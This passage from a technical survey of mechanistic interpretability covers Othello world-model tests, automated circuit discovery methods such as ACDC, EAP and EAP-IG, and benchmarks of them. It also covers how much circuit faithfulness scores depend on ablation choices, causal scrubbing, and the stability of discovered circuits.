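The synthetic version, which Nanda and colleagues also studied, passed easily. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had recovered the true world model, which supports the original claim for this version. The championship version failed, even though it completed every game legally when nobody interfered. Vafa and colleagues inferred that a model learns more of the underlying structure from random data than from real games. But the synthetic version also trained on more than a hundred times as many games, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of data or the amount made the difference.

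A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), instead tested whether a model uses the board when it learns something new. The researchers trained their own Othello models, then fine-tuned them on small datasets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that bases new tasks on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give the same answer for games that reach different boards.

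The transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different boards, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no prior Othello training, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore did not help the model on the first measure and made it worse on the second.

Vafa and colleagues suggested that the models group boards by which moves are legal. Every model they tested gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. They also fine-tuned models to output the full board. When the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board, which suggested that the models had recovered just enough of the board for the task they were trained on.

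This is compatible with the probing results for Othello-GPT. A linear probe learns to read all 64 squares from a very large number of games, whereas fine-tuning on a small dataset favours the information the model can use most easily. The activations can therefore contain the complete board, and the board can even guide the model's moves, while the model relies on something else when it learns a new task.

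## Finding circuits automatically

The researchers who found the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits chose by hand which connections to patch, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. In April 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates this search. Faster methods have largely replaced it, but several tests of those methods still rely on the same few hand-found circuits.

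### How ACDC searches

ACDC automates only the patching. People still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the units of the graph. They also set a threshold, $\tau$, for how much damage removing an edge may do. After ACDC returns a subgraph, people have to work out what its parts do.

Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the circuit so far. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with every edge in $H$, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
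2. At each node, test the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the value on the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Use KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. Remove the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Otherwise put the edge back, and go on to the next one.

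Suppose a model has two components, A and B. A reads the input, B reads the input and A, and the output reads A and B, which makes five edges. With a threshold of 0.10 and invented numbers, a run could go like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A to output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Remove |
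| A to B | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.71 | Keep |
| Input to B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | Remove |
| Input to A | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.84 | Keep |

This leaves a single chain from the input through A and B to the output. Its divergence from the full model is 0.11, which exceeds the threshold because the threshold applies to each removal separately and small losses add up.

The result can also depend on the order of the tests. If either A or B is enough to produce the right output, removing the first edge tested leaves the output right, so ACDC drops that edge. The other edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this kind of redundancy, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. In their experiments on induction, they got better results by reversing the usual order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer.

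### ACDC's scores on known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against published circuits. In one run on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were among the 262 in their version of the hand-found circuit. The run found only about a quarter of that circuit's edges but recovered all five of its component types. A run on IOI, using 50 sentences from a single template, took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed.

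Each of these runs used one threshold. For a broader comparison, the researchers varied the threshold and recorded how many of the known circuit's edges ACDC found and how many other edges it wrongly included. They summarized the results as the area under the resulting curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score 0.5.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two methods adapted from earlier work. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, balancing accuracy against circuit size. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

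| Task | Measurement used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

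ACDC did best on all three tasks with KL divergence, but worst on two of them with the measurements from the original studies. The researchers joined the points on each curve conservatively, so a method that scored below 0.5 did not necessarily do worse than guessing. The 68-edge run used probability difference, which gave ACDC its lowest score in the table. That run is therefore weak evidence of how ACDC would do on a new task, where nobody knows which threshold to pick.

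The type of ablation mattered as much. ACDC's KL score on IOI fell from 0.869 with corrupted prompts to 0.539 with zero ablation. Zero ablation did better on two tiny transformers made with tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights so that the circuit is known exactly. ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 on these with corrupted inputs and a perfect 1.000 on both with zero ablation. Whether the low scores reflect a failure of the search depends on which ablation defines the correct circuit.

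ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. When it searched for a circuit that maximizes the logit difference, it never kept the negative name movers, because they reduce that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

In the docstring model, ACDC found five of the eight heads in the published circuit, plus head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to improve performance. But the graph did not separate token positions, so it could not show that head 1.4 has different functions at different tokens.

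Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that did not require knowing the correct circuit in advance. They shuffled a model's weights to destroy its ability to do induction, then searched it for an induction circuit. HISP and Subnetwork Probing were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find one.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. On GPT-2 small, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, and larger models have many more edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

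$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ the input to $v$, and $L$ the measurement. The score is the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the sensitivity of $L$ to a small change in $v$'s input. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes for the changes and one backward pass for the sensitivities, however many edges there are. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

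EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks and on average. This is surprising, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly, and the approximation is poor. In the docstring model, EAP's scores explained 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, so Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC.

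EAP can miss an effect if the gradient is zero. Suppose the logit difference rises with an edge's value until that value reaches 2, then stays flat. The edge's value is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP's estimate is zero. KL divergence causes this problem at every edge. The unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is always zero. EAP therefore cannot use KL divergence, the measurement that had worked best for ACDC.

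Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The researchers found that five points were enough. In the example above, if the edge's value changes in proportion to the embeddings, the five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.6. The estimated change is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, close to the true −2.

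Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using a faithfulness scale on which 1 matches the full model and 0 matches its behaviour on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and by at least 0.2 for naming the country of a capital city. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

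EAP-IG's estimates for individual edges were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better. Even when EAP's circuits were unfaithful, they shared many components with circuits found by hand, so the researchers advised against using overlap in place of measuring faithfulness.

More recent work tries to correct the estimates directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to a patch. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

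$$\Delta \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

$M$ is the measurement, $\delta$ the change in the component's activation, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The calculation takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Researchers can limit it to components where the extra term is large compared with the original estimate. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients would have needed about 25 GPU-days per task. The correction also helped recover the known heads on IOI and greater-than.

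All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one policy for removing edges. After training on twelve behaviours, the policy also found circuits for behaviours outside its training set.

### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Most of the benchmark's scores are based on how circuits behave, so they don't require a reference circuit found by hand.

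The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so it cannot do well by choosing one favourable threshold. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two overall scores are

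$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how much a circuit's behavior differs from the model's, so lower is better. The table gives CMD on IOI. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit, and the last column shows how well each method found that circuit's edges, with 1 as a perfect score.

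| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
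| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, but its lead was not uniform. On the harder science questions in Llama, EAP scored 0.18 and EAP-IG scored 0.22. Real patching did badly on Qwen and was worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could run it on only a few examples. Real patching also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Their main comparison did not include ACDC.

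*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held later in 2025 on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so this is progress in finding helpful parts, not in reproducing the model. Another team discarded edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Its CMD was at least as good as EAP-IG's on IOI in all four models, but much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. CMD on IOI has little room left to improve, so harder tasks are now more useful for comparing methods.

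By 2026 EAP-IG had become easy to apply to different models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran it on six model families by changing only the model's name. But its IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 components, which is far from a small subgraph that a person could explain.

Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can also lead to the wrong choice. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, an edge-based form of Subnetwork Probing, on four tasks in pretrained models. For pairs of equally large circuits from the same method, they checked which circuit gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, which gave more valid years. The circuit that did worse on this test had the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP and 24.4%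 for EAP-IG.

On average, these mistakes made a difference of only about one or two percentage points. Some would occur anyway, because the two measures used different sets of 100 prompts and KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, not just the top answer. But the values supplied to the rest of the network also mattered. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the full model's values outside the circuits gave the better circuit the better score.

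### Problems with the answer key

Of the three language-model tasks, ACDC scored highest on docstrings, at 0.982, but that score measures how well it matched a reference circuit that cannot do the task alone. Conmy and colleagues built the reference circuit, a graph with 37 edges, from Heimersheim and Janiak's untested description of the connections between heads. When they ran it, the average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it scored a wrong name above the correct one. An ACDC circuit with 98 edges did much better, at 0.32, but at least 61 of its edges count as errors because they are not in the reference circuit.

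The other answer keys also depend on choices the original researchers did not make. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads, which Conmy and colleagues converted into 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. For greater-than, Conmy and colleagues left out many of the early connections to the heads' queries, which would have made up more than half of the circuit. Shi and colleagues later found that about half the edges in the greater-than circuit were unnecessary, so a search that correctly left them out would score lower.

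Geng and colleagues tested the published circuits against automatically found circuits of the same size. The table shows how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid year.

| Task | Hand-found circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
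| Docstring | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Completing acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

On average, none of the four methods beat the hand-found IOI circuit. Three of them did beat the docstring circuit, but even the best of them agreed with the model little more than a third of the time. Matching a published circuit is therefore reasonable evidence for a method on some tasks and very weak evidence on others.

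Models with built-in circuits avoid the need for an unreliable reference circuit, but they may be too easy as tests. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, KL faithfulness gave the better score to the worse circuit in 8.7% of pairs from such models and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained ones.

### Agents that explain circuits

Researchers have also begun to automate the step that ACDC leaves to people, working out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including those for IOI and greater-than. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching and other experiments, and wrote an explanation. GPT-5 then matched the explanations to the published ones.

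The agent's explanations often agreed with the experts', but so did those of a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles. It got the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads right but included two wrong heads in the duplicate token class. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit. An agent that appears to rediscover the IOI circuit may therefore be repeating what it learned from the paper by Wang and colleagues.

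It is hard to tell from the agent's work whether Claude was remembering the answers. It never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled data to see how much Claude relied on them. Accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory cannot account for everything. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude was remembering the answers or that the pattern was still detectable in the data.

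Some disagreements were probably due to the experts' mistakes. In a published circuit for IOI in Pythia-160M, head 2.6 is labeled a previous token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave most of its attention to the preceding token in only 42% of cases.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out memorization by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. They excluded the two IOI tasks. Their agent had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component did, and work out the overall task.

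With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the right role for 79% of components, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it identified 83% of the tasks. These circuits are very simple, averaging two components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. The written descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. Newer models may well do better, since they are much stronger at long programming tasks.

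Khan and colleagues also tested Claude on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly. This task is closer to the work researchers would want an agent to do, but the circuit had already been published, so memorization is again a risk.

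## How much a faithfulness score depends on the way it is measured

Wang and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness at 87% by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, keeping the circuit's own heads only at chosen token positions, and comparing average logit differences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (July 2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tried other reasonable tests on the same circuit and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%.

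### Six choices

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to decide six things:

1. The units of the graph, such as whole layers, heads and MLPs, or single neurons.
2. What to replace. This can be a component's whole output (a node), its output as one later component receives it (an edge), or a complete path from input to output.
3. The replacement value, which can be zero, an average, the value from another prompt, or a value produced by adding random noise to the input.
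4. Whether to intervene at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one.
6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers can restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, or ablate everything else in a clean run. The two tests can give different results because restored information can leave the circuit and reach the output through other components. When everything else is ablated, information can only travel through the circuit.

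Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies: the IOI, docstring, greater-than and ACDC papers, and work by Vig and colleagues on gender bias, by Meng and colleagues on factual recall, and by Nanda and others on how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. No two studies made the same measurement choices.

| Subject | Units | What they replaced | Replacement value | Token positions |
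|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Another prompt | All |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | Another prompt | Chosen |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes | Average | Chosen |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Another prompt | All |
| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Another prompt | All |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Another prompt | All |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Another prompt | Chosen |

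### The IOI circuit scored again

Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit with different combinations of ablation choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from individual ABC prompts instead of averages over many, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. It also fell when they ablated at every token position instead of treating the circuit's chosen positions separately.

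Wang and colleagues' hypothesis specifies both connections and token positions, so the test that best matches it ablates edges and treats each position separately. The median score on this test was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone scores the right name higher relative to the wrong one than GPT-2 small does. This suggests that the circuit leaves out connections that narrow the gap between the two names in the full model.

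Smaller details also affected the score. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. It was also consistently higher for BABA sentences, where the subject comes first, than for ABBA sentences. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm doesn't explain why the order should matter.

### Averages and single prompts

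Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One can also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Let $d_C$ be the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $d_M$ the model's:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]} \times 100\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C}{d_M}\right] \times 100\%$$

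Two made-up prompts are enough to separate the formulas.

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues' formula gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, and the other formula gives 137.5%. The circuit was off by a full logit on both prompts, but Wang and colleagues' formula still gives 100% because the errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out. On the real IOI prompts, the other formula also gave substantially higher scores.

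Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The researchers concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the spread is largely harmless. They measured the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the model's as a percentage of the model's. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, a circuit with 31 edges was off by 27%, but some larger circuits were off by about 8,000%. The extreme values came mostly from prompts where the model showed almost no preference, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The absolute gap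 tended to be smaller on those prompts.

They also found a reason why circuits do relatively badly on prompts where the model's preference is weak. When the preference is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total when the preference is weak, and a small circuit leaves most of them out. Wu and colleagues prefer the formula that averages first because it gives these prompts less weight.

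This convincingly explains the outliers, but the average alone is still not enough. Averaging first also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the two-prompt example. Reporting the typical gap in logits alongside the percentage would avoid both problems.

### No ablation is always the strictest

The docstring circuit's faithfulness score also depended on the test. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges outside the circuit, it scored much higher if they replaced activations with averages than with values from another prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak had ablated nodes, using values from another prompt. They would have trusted their circuit less if they had ablated edges with those values, but more if they had ablated edges with averages. Scores were low when the circuit's heads were left intact only at its stated token positions, which suggests that the heads also contribute significantly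 at other positions.

The circuit for athletes' sports shows why the replacement value matters. The model has to choose between football, basketball and baseball, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Mean-ablating the entire model gave roughly that accuracy. Resample ablation gave 0%, both for the entire model and for the circuit, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. Nanda and the other researchers were trying to find where the model recalls the sport, not to describe a full circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their account.

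Averages gave higher scores in these cases, but other studies have found the reverse. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, tests its circuits with values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers switched to averages, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the circuits found with patching were less satisfying.

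Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already studied some of these options in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They compared replacement values from other prompts with random noise, logit differences with probabilities, and patching one layer with patching several. They warned that noise can push a model far outside its usual range of activations, which is a reason to use values from a similar prompt instead. Miller and colleagues studied more choices and did not recommend one method for every purpose.

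An easy precaution is to repeat the test with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, and reruns its main experiments with averages in place of zeros.

### An answer key made with a different ablation

Miller and colleagues also explained ACDC's low scores on the two models compiled with tracr. At each token, one of these models outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

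The model has two layers with one head each. Conmy and colleagues' answer key included an edge from the input to the head in the second layer. That edge carries only the position of each token, which the model needs. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with zero erases the positions and breaks the model.

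The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but scored the results against ground-truth circuits that are correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the ground-truth circuits for resample ablation instead, and adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges, all three search methods recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly.

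They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. If finding the positions is part of the task, the edge belongs in the circuit. They recommended zero ablation for an IOI circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation for one that should only choose between the names.

The compiled model is strong evidence for this, since both answer keys are correct, but for different questions. The choice is less clear in GPT-2 small because zero ablation removes both the information that a name is due and the ordinary background signal that later components rely on. A low score could reflect the loss of either.

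The conclusion also applies to only some of the differences Miller and colleagues measured. Neither the number of ABC prompts in an average nor the order of averaging and dividing changes what the circuit has to do, so these are ordinary measurement problems. Miller and colleagues themselves say that some other choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges.

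### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts matter, but not what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test of both. Researchers write down their explanation as a small graph of calculations and match each calculation to a part of the model. They then replace activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to tell whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The researchers think that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C does nothing relevant. The test makes two kinds of replacement:

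- On the input (5, 6, 7), it can give A its value from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- It can give C its value from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements at once, choosing the other inputs at random. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research argued for replacing a component's output with its value on a random other input. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work with the component deleted. The replacement removes that information while keeping everything else typical.

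The researchers first applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They explained its behavior with three claims about its heads. The model kept 88% of its performance when they tested the first two claims together, 84% with the first and third, and 72% with all three. More specific claims allow more replacements, so the score tends to fall as an explanation becomes more detailed.

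For induction in a two-layer model, the standard explanation had a faithfulness score of only 35%. A revised explanation scored 86%. It let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the first layer, and it treated three first-layer heads separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' later path-patching study found similar gaps in the standard explanation.

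A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. The test can also overrate a circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in IOI. It can be too strict when a component tracks a continuous quantity, because it allows replacements only between inputs with exactly the same value.

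Researchers rarely run the full test. Miller and colleagues left out tests of complete paths because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood Research authors, later gave other reasons: the method is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and he thinks the field isn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful. He called the results for IOI mediocre and said they helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. In reply, another researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well.

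Later work is consistent with his assessment. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studies models trained with most of their weights at zero to make circuits easier to find. Even so, the paper describes its circuits as not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

Shi and colleagues put their three strict tests in statistical terms:

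- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts and do worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
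|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled models show that a circuit can pass all three tests. But the equivalence test measures only how often the circuit does better than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that did slightly worse on nearly every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Shi and colleagues also say they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

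In an easier test, removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The results of this kind of test also depend on the ablation method. When ablation used values from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared with zero ablation.

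Beating random circuits is also a weak test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beats all 100. Since they all pass, the test cannot help researchers choose between two candidate circuits.

### Circuits that change with the sample

The search for a circuit is as sensitive to method as the test of its faithfulness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average in a survey. When they patched individual edges in GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With EAP, which estimates these effects from gradients, the variation was often larger than the average.

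Méloux and colleagues drew 100 samples from each original set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each sample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models, which is about what two 100-edge circuits would have if they shared 72 edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

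Changing the search settings had a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for greater-than had an overlap of only 0.086, and two for IOI had 0.071. These figures look worse than they are because the circuits were tiny. The greater-than circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. The IOI circuits had 6 and 9 edges, and both disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts. There is little reason to expect two circuits that cannot do the task to overlap, so the IOI comparison is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

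Some of the instability comes from the search method and can be reduced. Where EAP-IG uses an average gradient, Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value at that step:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k} \left(a_{k+1} - a_k\right)$$

Here $a$ is the edge's value and $L$ the measurement. Suppose $a$ rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three steps, and the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. CEAP gives the true effect, 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. On different samples from the same template, CEAP found circuits that overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the set of examples changes.

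### More than one correct circuit

Better estimates would not help if several circuits were equally correct, a problem called non-identifiability in statistics. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for it in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

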